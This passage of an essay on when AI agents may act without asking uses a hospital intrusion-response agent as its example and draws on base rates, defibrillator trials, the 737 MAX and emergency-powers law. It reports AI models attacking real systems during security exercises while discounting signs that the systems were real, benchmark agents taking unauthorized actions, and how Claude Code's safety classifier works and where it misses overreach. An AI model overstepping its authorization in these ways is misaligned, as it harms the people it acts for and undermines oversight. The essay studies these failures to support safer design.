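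More detailed rules reduce the disagreement, but the first details added help most. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) audited moderation decisions in online communities against three versions of the same rules. With the headings alone, 18.2 percent of decisions were ambiguous. Adding short descriptions and examples reduced the share to 8.8 percent, and using the full text with all its exceptions reduced it only slightly further, to 7.4 percent. Vague rules caused trouble mainly for decisions to remove a post, because moderators need a rule that authorizes a removal but can approve any post that breaks no rule. An agent that acts without asking also needs a rule that authorizes its action, so vague wording is a particular problem for pre-authorization.

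The legal scholar Eric Posner, however, described experiments in which AI models applied the governing law with complete consistency to a problem about which jurisdiction's law should decide a case. Human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made errors, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026). But that problem had governing rules to apply, so the result is weak evidence that models would interpret phrases like "serious threat" consistently. A consistent misreading is also easier to correct than one that varies, but the agent will repeat it on every workstation until somebody notices.

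Dong and colleagues tested whether vague wording is necessary for agreement, as drafters sometimes argue. In two large public discussions, they found that more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support.

The hospital would probably do best to combine the two forms. A score above 0.9 permits disconnection unless the machine seems to be in use for a patient's care, in which case the agent must ask. The vague part can then only narrow the agent's permission.

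### How often the alarm is right

Suppose that 10 of the hospital's 10,000 workstations are compromised. The detector catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the other 9,990, which is about 50 machines. The agent therefore disconnects about 59 workstations, of which only 9, or about 15 percent, are compromised. There are so many healthy machines that even a 0.5 percent error rate produces more false alarms than there are intrusions.

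The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging evidence without considering how common the thing in question is. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) imagines a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be real, and Axelsson expected that people would stop caring about the alarms. An agent authorized in advance to respond would still act on every alarm.

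Catching more intruders barely helps, as the hospital's figures show:

| Detector | Right disconnections | Wrong disconnections | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Catches all 10 intrusions | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy machines | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Wrongly flags 0.01% of healthy machines | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The original detector would do much better during an outbreak. If 1,000 workstations were compromised, it would catch 900 and wrongly flag 45, so 95 percent of the disconnections would be correct. The hospital could therefore require less evidence before disconnecting workstations on nights when its staff have already confirmed an attack. The 99 percent precision that Microsoft gives for its automatic isolation of workstations likewise depends on how common attacks were where Microsoft measured it, so a hospital with fewer attacks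 should expect lower precision from the same software.

Checking more often makes the problem worse. If the detector's errors are independent from one hourly sweep to the next, it will flag about 390 healthy machines in a night, and only about 2.5 percent of the flagged machines will be compromised. Under the same assumption, requiring two flags in a row would cut the false alarms from 50 per sweep to about one for every four pairs of sweeps, but it would delay action by an hour and miss roughly one more intruder. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is expensive when hackers are rare, and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Real errors are seldom independent, however; the hospital's new imaging software, for example, would look just as suspicious an hour later.

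### When acting beats asking

An alarm that is right 15 percent of the time could still justify disconnecting a machine without asking, if waiting did enough harm. The derivation that follows is this text's own, though it uses the ordinary method of comparing expected costs. It needs five quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the threat is real
- *F*, the cost of a wrong action
- *D*, the harm done while the agent waits for an answer
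- *c*, the cost of asking, such as waking a technician
- *h*, the chance that the human stops a wrong action

Assume that the human approves every justified action, and that a justified action costs nothing in itself. If the agent acts at once, it causes a loss only when the threat is absent, so its expected cost is $(1-p)F$. If it asks, it always pays *c*. When the threat is real, the hospital also suffers *D* before the approval arrives. When the threat is absent, the human lets the wrong action through with probability $1-h$. Acting is better when

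$$(1-p)F < c + pD + (1-p)(1-h)F,$$

which simplifies to

$$p > \frac{hF - c}{hF + D}.$$

The table gives the resulting bar for a wrong disconnection that costs 9 units.

| Harm from waiting (*D*) | Cost of asking (*c*) | Chance the human stops an error (*h*) | Act unasked if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.60 |

The formula omits *T*, the damage the threat would do if nobody ever responded. *T* determines whether any response is worthwhile, because acting is better than doing nothing when *p* exceeds $F/(F+T)$. With *F* at 9 and *T* at 90, that threshold is about 0.09, and the hospital's 15 percent exceeds it. But if waiting adds only 1 unit of harm, acting unasked requires a *p* above 0.9, so the agent should call the technician. A threat can be large enough to justify waking someone at 3 a.m. and still not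 justify acting without them. The main justification for acting without them is the harm that builds up during the wait. People may confuse this harm with the total damage because large threats often spread quickly too.

Most emergency clauses specify the kind or size of the danger, such as war or disaster, but not the harm that waiting would cause. South Korea's 1948 constitution came closer to addressing delay by allowing emergency decrees only if there was no time to summon the National Assembly. Brüning's budget decree of July 1930 would have been hard to justify under such a test, because the Reichstag was already sitting.

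The hospital can change *D* as well as estimate it. In the model from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a human takes 1/*a* periods on average to respond and each period of waiting does harm *w*, so the expected harm from waiting is *w*/*a*. If a night-shift technician answers in two minutes, there is much less reason to disconnect automatically. The agent can also keep looking for evidence while it waits. In one of the paper's examples, it stops looking after five failed searches.

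If the reviewer is free and perfect, *D* would have to exceed about 5.5 times *F* at 15 percent precision, because there are about 5.5 wrong disconnections for every right one. At 99 percent, the threshold falls to one ninety-ninth of *F*. Microsoft's rule is therefore easy to defend if its precision figure holds for the customer, but the hospital's rule is hard to defend unless an intruder does serious damage within the hour.

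An inattentive reviewer lowers the threshold for acting without approval, as the third row of the table shows, and reviewers who see many requests do let bad ones through. The threshold falls because asking achieves less, not because the agent's action is any safer. If *h* is zero, the formula always favors acting over asking, but doing nothing may be better than either.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) calculates similar thresholds for a robot that has failed at a task and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person, who answers correctly 80 percent of the time. A correct repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question carries a penalty of 3. The robot should then act if its diagnosis is more than about 59 percent likely to be right. If the penalty for a question is 1, the threshold rises to 82 percent, and if the penalty is 10, the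 robot should never ask. Pathak and Krishna call the threshold classical and treat its inputs as the hard part.

*CATWAY* (2026) adds refusing as a third choice, alongside acting and asking, and assigns a separate penalty to each kind of mistake. With these penalties, a robot deciding whether an instruction is clear or ambiguous must be about 83 percent sure that it is clear before acting. If the instruction might be unsafe rather than ambiguous, the threshold rises to about 95 percent, and the robot asks when choices are tied.

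All these formulas need a trustworthy *p*, and an agent's stated confidence may not supply one. Pathak and Krishna tested six open models that take in images and text. When the models worked from camera images, their stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right. In three of the six combinations of model and task tested for the effect of answer order, moving "cannot be determined" from last to first cut refusals from 78–100 percent to 0–6 percent. The models also asked about equally often when a question became four times as expensive. These small models are well behind the strongest ones of 2026, which may do better. Either way, a hospital can set *p* to the share of past alarms at each score that turned out to be right.

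### Defibrillators that wait longer

Researchers have tested this kind of threshold in a randomized trial of implanted defibrillators. The device monitors the heartbeat and, if the heart beats too fast for too long, treats it with rapid pacing or an electric shock without human approval. Doctors long thought that low thresholds and short detection times were necessary to prevent sudden death. According to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, they accepted more unnecessary shocks in exchange.

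The MADIT-RIT trial (Moss et al., 2012) randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three device settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. The patients were at high risk of a dangerous heart rhythm but had no history of one. Wrongful therapy here means pacing or a shock for a rhythm that the device was not supposed to treat.

| Setting | When the device treats | Patients with wrongful therapy | Deaths |
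|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | From 170 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds; from 200 after 1 second | 20% | 6.6% |
| High-rate | From 200 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds | 4% | 3.2% |
| Delayed | From 170 beats a minute after 60 seconds; from 200 after 12 seconds; from 250 after 2.5 seconds | 5% | 4.3% |

Both stricter triggers cut wrongful therapy by about three-quarters or more, and fainting did not become significantly more common. Deaths fell by about half under the high-rate setting. The drop in deaths under the delayed setting narrowly missed statistical significance. Only 71 people died in the trial, so the size of either effect is uncertain.

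Therapy for rhythms that the device *was* supposed to treat also fell, from 22 percent of patients under the conventional setting to 9 and 6 percent under the others. Many of those rhythms evidently stopped without help, so the conventional devices had identified them correctly but treated them unnecessarily. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* points out that stopping a fast rhythm does not show that the patient would otherwise have died. In the act-or-ask formula, *p* therefore has to be the chance that the action is needed, which may be well below the chance that the detector has applied the right label.

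In an editorial on the trial, which Stuart quotes in *AHA*, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff recommended "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". Devices would then systematically miss some important arrhythmias, but he accepted this because patients would do better overall. Recommended settings changed accordingly. *Cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator in non‐ischemic and ischemic patients* describes a new recommendation that devices wait 60 seconds before treating heart rates from 170 beats a minute, or only monitor them.

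The hospital can't assume this result applies to its workstations, because a fast heartbeat often settles within a minute, while an intruder who has reached one workstation may use that minute to reach another. But it can use the same method to learn how much harm waiting does, by leaving some low-scoring alarms to a technician and recording what happens to those machines.

### One sensor and repeated activation

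Waiting for a bad reading to pass doesn't help if the sensor is broken. On the Boeing 737 MAX, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved part of the tail to push the nose down when the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. It could act only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.

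On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor that triggered MCAS read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the pilots brought it back up. MCAS could activate again five seconds after a correction, and it did because the reading was still high. Indonesian investigators found that the crew countered it more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A false reading also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and 157 people died.

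The base-rate problem applies here too. Airliners very seldom reach a dangerous angle of attack with the flaps retracted, so an extreme reading from a single sensor may well be a fault. A second sensor could have exposed the fault at once, unlike further readings from the first. The pilots' corrections were also evidence, because a trigger is probably wrong if the crew has undone its action ten times, but MCAS started over after each correction.

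Boeing's redesign, which the US aviation regulator approved in November 2020, changed both features. The software now compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than a set amount. It also activates only once for each high reading. The hospital could adopt the same two conditions. Its agent would need a second, differently built source of evidence before disconnecting a machine. If a technician reconnected the machine, the agent would have to ask before disconnecting it again on the same evidence.

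### Permission that rests on a false fact

Some permissions depend on a fact that nobody lists as a condition. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude AI models had broken into real outside systems during security exercises. The exercises asked the models to find secret information on a fictional company's computers. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. If that had been true, attacking anything within reach would have been harmless. But the models were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with the partner that built the exercises.

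Anthropic's fuller assessment, published in September, covers four incidents and seven runs. None of the instructions named which systems the models were allowed to attack. The permission therefore rested on the claim that everything was simulated, and when that claim was false, the instructions set no other limit.

The models responded differently to signs that they were dealing with real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, because the company was reachable and shared the fictional target's name. An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a copy, and stopped when it later realized its mistake. Its stopping may have been luck, because it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from the same point.

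Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. When separate copies of the model assessed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, they judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in about 1 percent of its steps. In July Anthropic had explained the incidents mostly as operational failures in which the models believed they were in a simulation. By September it considered the behavior misaligned and described it as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. It still thought the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

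Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 incident also offer evidence on how to word a permission. Adding evidence that the systems were real made the model much more likely to say they were, but hardly changed what it did. One unambiguous statement that a target was on the public internet ended that line of attack in every rerun, although in 22 percent of them the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped the model immediately in 90 percent of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in 40 percent when the model had taken three more steps since the reminder.

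A principal therefore cannot count on an agent to notice that the facts behind its permission have changed, or to give the change much weight if it does. It is safer to write those facts into the trigger as explicit conditions. In the security exercises, that would have meant listing the permitted targets and having a separate program check the internet connection before each run and block any address not on the list. The hospital's rule also assumes, without stating it, that a nurse can do without any workstation that is disconnected at night. If the hospital moves its night pharmacy onto those machines, that assumption will be false, but the wording of the rule will be the same.

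## Who decides whether the condition has been met

Someone or something has to compare the hospital's trigger with the facts every night, however carefully the trigger is worded. The Roman Republic separated that kind of judgment from the power that followed from it. A Roman dictator was an official who took over the full powers of the state for a single task. One of the two consuls, the elected heads of the government, named him, usually on the Senate's advice. The dictator outranked both consuls, so a consul who declared an emergency gave up command and had a good reason not to declare one lightly.

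Rome used the arrangement often. Van den Berge's *Roman Dictatorship* counts 88 dictatorships from 501 BC to the defeat of Carthage in 202 BC, 12 of them while Hannibal's army was in Italy. Each dictator had a stated task, such as fighting a war or holding an election when the consuls could not, and custom required him to resign when he had finished it. The Romans judged each threat as it came and never defined the trigger.

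The formal rules probably deserve less credit than later admirers gave them. Building on work by the legal historian Marc de Wilde, van den Berge argues that a religious, moral and legal duty of good faith restrained dictators more than any fixed rule did. Even the six-month limit was not firm. The early records also mix legend with history, so the lack of reported abuse before the first century BC is weaker evidence than it looks. Having a separate person decide is a safeguard only if that person can refuse and has some reason to. Sulla, in 82 BC, and later Caesar had themselves appointed by people who went through the formalities but were hardly free to refuse. The countersignature in Article 48 failed in a similar way once the chancellor who had to sign a decree was the man who had asked for it.

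### Executives that judge their own emergencies

Most modern constitutions separate the two roles less than Rome did. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* reports that the share of emergency constitutions that let the head of state declare an emergency has risen from 59 percent in 1950 to 81 percent, largely because countries that became independent in the 1950s and 1960s gave their heads of state this power. Many constitutions also let the head of state issue decrees during the emergency, so one person can both declare it and use the powers. Legislatures declared emergencies in only about 10 percent of countries in 2010, up from 4 percent in 1979.

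Where a second body must approve the emergency declaration, it is most often the first or only chamber of the legislature (39 percent of cases) or both chambers (19 percent). In 14 percent it is the cabinet, whose members may owe their jobs to the person they are supposed to check. *The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) distinguishes the Roman model from a legislative one, in which parliament monitors the executive's use of emergency powers, investigates abuses and decides on extensions. Under the legislative model, much of the outside judgment comes after the executive has begun to act.

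The US Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in the 1970s to limit emergency powers scattered through nearly 200 years of statutes, but the president still declares the emergency. A declaration unlocks 137 powers, by the count given in *Our national non-emergencies, or A Panegyric to Orwell*, an essay from the Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that thinks presidents declare emergencies far too easily.

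Courts could supply the independent judgment, but they tend to defer to the executive on whether an emergency exists. The usual reason is that only the executive has the information, decisiveness and speed that a crisis demands, a claim that *The Bound Executive* (2021) questions with evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic. An older tradition goes further, holding that judgment in a crisis belongs to the leader and that no court should second-guess it. New Rambler Review's *The Safety of the People Is the Supreme Law* traces this idea from Machiavelli to Carl Schmitt. Schmitt, who had warned in 1924 about the missing statute on Article 48, defined the sovereign as "he who decides on the state of exception" (quoted in *From Schmitt to Foucault*).

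The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes took a more demanding view, according to *Holmes on Emergencies*. He treated both the existence and the end of an emergency as questions of fact. Judges should take officials' claims as important information but decide for themselves, and should say as soon as possible when an emergency has begun or ended.

Holmes's position seems right in principle, but a judge who follows it may still have little evidence except what the executive provides. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), for example, the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast and accepted the army's judgment that they posed a danger. A reviewer who depends on the official's account of the facts provides little check. The same problem arises when one program checks another.

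### The acting agent as judge

An AI agent that decides whether its own trigger condition has been met is like a president who declares an emergency and then uses the emergency powers. Surapani and colleagues argue that the agent planning a task is "not an inherently trusted decision-maker" and that a separate enforcement point should check each of its tool calls. Two benchmarks from 2026 show how agents behave without such a check.

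In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its principal had not authorized. For each case, they wrote down the instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions would overstep. They expanded the cases into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and tells the agent to consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but has no permission to post there from the user's account, though nothing in the simulated environment prevents it from doing so. A simulated user will answer questions but does not volunteer which actions are unauthorized.

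Zhang and colleagues tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses. (A harness is the software that runs a model in a loop and connects it to tools.) Across all 24 configurations, the agents overstepped in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for the best configuration, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6 percent for the worst, which used the Chinese model GLM 5.3.

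The agents overstepped at about the same rate at low reasoning effort (19.3 percent) as at high effort (19.1 percent). They also overstepped in 19.1 percent of the runs in which they finished the task, so a principal who checks only whether the work got done will miss these cases. They overstepped in 17.9 percent of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and 20.8 percent when it would not, a difference small enough to be chance.

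Agents overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, compared with 21.6 percent of runs in which they did not. The share of runs in which they asked ranged from 8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 46 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Asking may well keep agents within bounds, but the difference could also arise because agents ask more readily on tasks where the boundary is easy to see. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the harness, the reasoning effort and the subject area, but this does not rule out the second explanation.

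The 19.2 percent figure is a failure rate on difficult cases. Every task was derived from a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and each one puts some pressure on the agent to do it again. Their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what the user authorized is therefore too strong. The rate is probably lower in ordinary use, though the benchmark could also have missed some overstepping because it counted only the actions listed in advance.

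*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested the judgment more directly. A model reads an instruction, some context and one proposed action, then chooses whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The 156 scenarios include 48 matched pairs that are meant to differ in a single feature. In one pair, the user wants generated files cleaned out of a downloads folder. One scenario proposes moving a thumbnail image to the trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, and the other proposes deleting it permanently.

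The answers depended heavily on how Pochampally presented the question. Across five equivalent formats, such as a menu of options or a shorter version of the same text, how often GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, chose to act varied by up to 52.5 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 varied by only 4.2 points, so instability of this size isn't inevitable, but a hospital would have to test its own agent to learn how much the format affects it.

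Agreement with human judges is a poor substitute for such a test. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looked for risky words and for phrases suggesting a missing fact. It agreed with the human labels more often than eight of the ten models did, yet its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. (The labels came from three computer science students who agreed with one another only moderately, so the benchmark is better evidence of instability than of who was right.)

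The most useful result for choosing a decider is that models stop to ask less often when acting than when judging. This was true of every model in a second experiment, which presented some of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of stopping to ask fell from 47.5 percent to 4.2 percent. When the models were only judging, the willingness of all ten to act dropped by 78 to 100 points if the user had not asked for the action. Zhang and colleagues' agents, by contrast, took unauthorized actions in about a fifth of their runs.

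The two benchmarks used different tasks and mostly different models, and Pochampally changed several things at once between judging and acting, so the cause of the gap is not yet known. Still, the gap suggests that a model might judge another agent's proposed action better than its own next step.

Explicit rules prevented most of the errors. When a written policy determined the right decision, the three models Pochampally tested got 97.3 to 100 percent of cases right, and their few errors were all unnecessary questions. This supports the advice to write triggers as exact rules where possible, but the test cases stated the relevant facts. An agent that must establish the facts itself can still misapply a clear rule, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it discounted the signs that its targets were real.

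### The person who is asked

If the agent's judgment is in doubt, a human can decide instead. By default, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, long asked its user for approval before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that a checking program would take over these approvals for most individual users and small teams. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence behind the change.

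For its main experiment, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

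The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The share they stopped fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

In real use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That proves little by itself, because most prompts are harmless and even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all of them. The experiment is more informative because the correct answer was always no.

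Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those in which a human approved the commands, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent under the checking program. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because another model graded the harm.

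There are good reasons to doubt that 13.6 percent applies to people in general. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and had a new default to justify. The testers also had no stake in the code, and a programmer who might lose a week of work would presumably read more carefully, though it's hard to say how much more. But the commands were plainly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, so a subtler command during ordinary work could get less attention.

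The same announcement provides the strongest evidence against dismissing people as reviewers. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time. Many of these rejections probably mean only that the user wanted something done differently, so they don't measure how well people spot danger, but they do show that people read a plan and form a view of it. Plans concern something the user understands and cares about, and they come up less often than single commands, which can reach the same person dozens or hundreds of times a day.

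If *h* in the act-or-ask formula is 0.136, with *F* at 9, *D* at 1 and no penalty for asking, the threshold for acting without asking falls from 0.90 to about 0.55. That is as much a reason to fix the approval process as to let the agent act without asking. The hospital could send its technician fewer requests and describe the ward and patients each one affects. It could also measure its own *h* by including occasional test requests with known answers. If the technician approved whole plans instead, they would still miss a bad command inside a good plan.

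### A separate program as judge

The program that replaced most of these prompts is a classifier, here a language model whose only job is to allow or block what the agent proposes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering account, explains how it works:

1. Fixed rules let through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. They also let through edits inside the project's own folder, which the user can review and undo.
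2. Everything else, including system commands and requests to websites, goes to the classifier. It gives a one-word answer and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the agent proceeds.
3. If it blocks, the same model looks at the same material again, this time reasoning before it answers. It compares the action with more than twenty rules on what to block, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for.
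4. If it still blocks, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without evading the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops.

The two stages exist because one model call can't both use little compute and be accurate. In a test on 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic employees, the quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 percent. The second stage cut that to 0.4 percent but also released some actions the first stage had rightly stopped. In 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the share that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 percent.

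The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not sway the classifier toward a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user had already approved something. In its tests, adding the agent's text and the results back made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Hiding the user's messages as well gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

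This design prevents the agent from arguing for its action, so it avoids the problem courts face when they rely on the executive for the facts of an emergency. But the classifier has no other source of facts. If an agent tries to cancel a computing job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. It can judge whether the user's words cover the action much better than whether the agent is right about the situation. The hospital's trigger is a claim about the state of a machine, so a program like this could supplement the detector but not replace it.

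Handing work to a second agent would create another gap. The second agent receives the first agent's instructions where a user's message would normally appear, so anything the first agent orders looks authorized. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the handoff as well, while it can still identify the instruction as coming from an agent and not from the user.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This is a problem for pre-authorization because the user's consent is a few words written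 earlier, without the particular action in mind.

The 17 percent figure is also uncertain because, with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. All 52 came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterward, so the test excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

In the study with the 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89 percent, and did equally well early and late in a session. That is better than the 83 percent it caught in the earlier test, but the study's commands were clearly dangerous while the 52 real cases often turned on what a user had meant, so the comparison says little about whether the classifier improved. Anthropic gives the number of commands on which person and program disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

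| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Running both checks and letting either one stop the action would have stopped 943 commands in this study, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked and about 5 percent of those it allowed. Six is a small number, but the testers seem to have been least alert to the commands the classifier missed. A hospital that adds an inattentive reviewer behind a program therefore cannot assume that the two error rates will multiply, as they would if the checks were independent.

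The classifier's false alarms do less damage than the hospital detector's. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, at the earlier error rates, the classifier would stop about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and wrongly stop about 40 others. Only about one block in six would be right, which is nearly as bad as the hospital's 15 percent. But after a wrong block, the agent usually has to make just one more attempt, whereas a wrong disconnection takes a workstation away from a nurse. The check is also fast enough for an agent to run before every risky action with almost no harmful delay, even in an emergency that leaves no time to wake anyone.

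Returning to human approval after repeated blocks is a sensible way to restrain an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions. It is less useful when the classifier misses a dangerous action, since an action it allows never counts toward the three blocks. The person asked to approve may also be deep into a long session, when the testers stopped only about one dangerous command in twenty. Repeated blocks give that person a reason for suspicion that the testers never had, so they may check more carefully, but the study did not test this.

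The classifier may also be less independent than it appears. In the version the engineering account describes, it ran on a Claude model and checked another Claude model. The classifier has no task to finish, which removes one reason for overreach, but two models from the same developer may well share blind spots.

Anthropic said the early version of the program was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that users review changes to such infrastructure themselves. That advice is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own study unless it means a different kind of review from the one the testers gave.

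### Dividing the judgment at the hospital

The hospital can divide the decision between the detector and a few lines of ordinary code. The detector can supply the score, and the code can check whether it exceeds 0.9 and whether the time is between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Neither check requires a language model, and the agent should not be able to edit the code. Claude Code's default rules similarly block an agent from changing its own permission settings.

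The exception for machines that seem to be in use for a patient's care does require judgment. A separate model could make that judgment from the ward's login records and medication schedule, without reading the agent's reasons for disconnecting the machine. If the answer was unclear, it would send the case to the technician. Wrongly concluding that no patient is using the machine is more serious than an unnecessary referral, which leads to a phone call and some delay, so the hospital should first test how often the model misses a patient.

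The technician could then decide whether the hospital is under attack and the agent may act on weaker evidence for the rest of the night, which is the question best suited to a person. It would come up a few times a year, the technician would have the whole situation in view, and the decision would give power to the agent rather than to the technician. The technician would also have something like the consul's reason to hesitate, since whoever declares the attack will have to help reconnect the machines in the morning.

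## Limiting what the system may do once the condition is met

Even if the detector is right about an intruder, the time is 2 a.m., and no patient needs the workstation, the agent still has to know the limits on what it may do. Article 48 of the Weimar constitution allowed the president to take whatever measures were necessary, which left the president to decide which measures were excessive. Later emergency law limits the power itself, even when everyone agrees that the emergency is real.

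### Limits that hold in a real emergency

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, lets a government suspend some of its obligations when a public emergency threatens the life of the nation. Article 4 permits this only "to the extent strictly required by the exigencies of the situation". This proportionality requirement means that a measure may be no harsher than the danger demands. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said in 2001 that it covers how long a measure lasts, how much territory it affects and what it restricts. The Reichstag Fire Decree would have failed on all three, since it suspended seven rights across the whole country until further notice.

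Proportionality is a standard in Kaplow's sense, so somebody has to apply it case by case. In an example Anthropic gives from its own offices, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account, although a much weaker role would also have worked, and the checking program blocked the assignment.

The hospital can make most of these comparisons in advance. If blocking a workstation's connections to other workstations would stop an intruder from spreading, the agent should do that first and leave the nurse's connection to the drug chart open.

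Article 4 also names rights that a government may not suspend even in an emergency, including the right to life, freedom from torture and slavery, and freedom of thought and religion. The Weimar Constitution instead listed the rights that the president could suspend, including personal liberty. The Covenant's protected list leaves out personal liberty, so a government may still detain people more freely in an emergency. But the committee has said that a government must not weaken a detainee's right to challenge the detention in court, because the protected rights depend on that right.

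Ferejohn and Pasquino also describe emergency powers as conservative, meaning that whoever holds them may suspend parts of the legal order to save it but may not use them to change it permanently. Sulla broke this principle when he used his dictatorship to rewrite Rome's constitution. Ebert's economic decrees strained it too, though less dramatically, because some were still in force seven years later.

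A hospital can't always safely return to its earlier setup after an attack, because the attack may have exposed a flaw in it. If the agent reconnects a workstation without fixing its flaw, the same intruder can return. But fixing the flaw is a permanent change, so under the conservative principle the agent may only propose it, and the staff decide through their usual process.

### The tariff ruling of 2026

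A recent American case shows how a court can enforce a limit on an emergency power without ruling on the emergency. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 requires a president to identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad and declare a national emergency. The president may then take certain listed actions, including to "regulate" imports. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs in response. The rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. Several small businesses and 12 states sued.

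In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three on 20 February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The Court did not decide whether drugs or trade deficits amounted to an emergency. It also did not need to resolve the government's claim that nobody could review the president's declaration, because the tariffs were unlawful even if the emergency was real.

Six justices agreed on how to read the text. IEEPA's list contains nine verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", but does not mention tariffs or duties. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax.

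The hospital should treat locking a user's account as a separate power that it has either granted or withheld. Otherwise, an agent that may disconnect a workstation might conclude that it may also lock the user's account, which seems less drastic. Defenders of the tariffs reasonably made the same kind of argument. IEEPA allows a ban on imports, and a tariff is milder, so the power to ban imports might seem to include the power to impose tariffs. The Court answered that tariffs differ in kind from the listed powers because they raise revenue.

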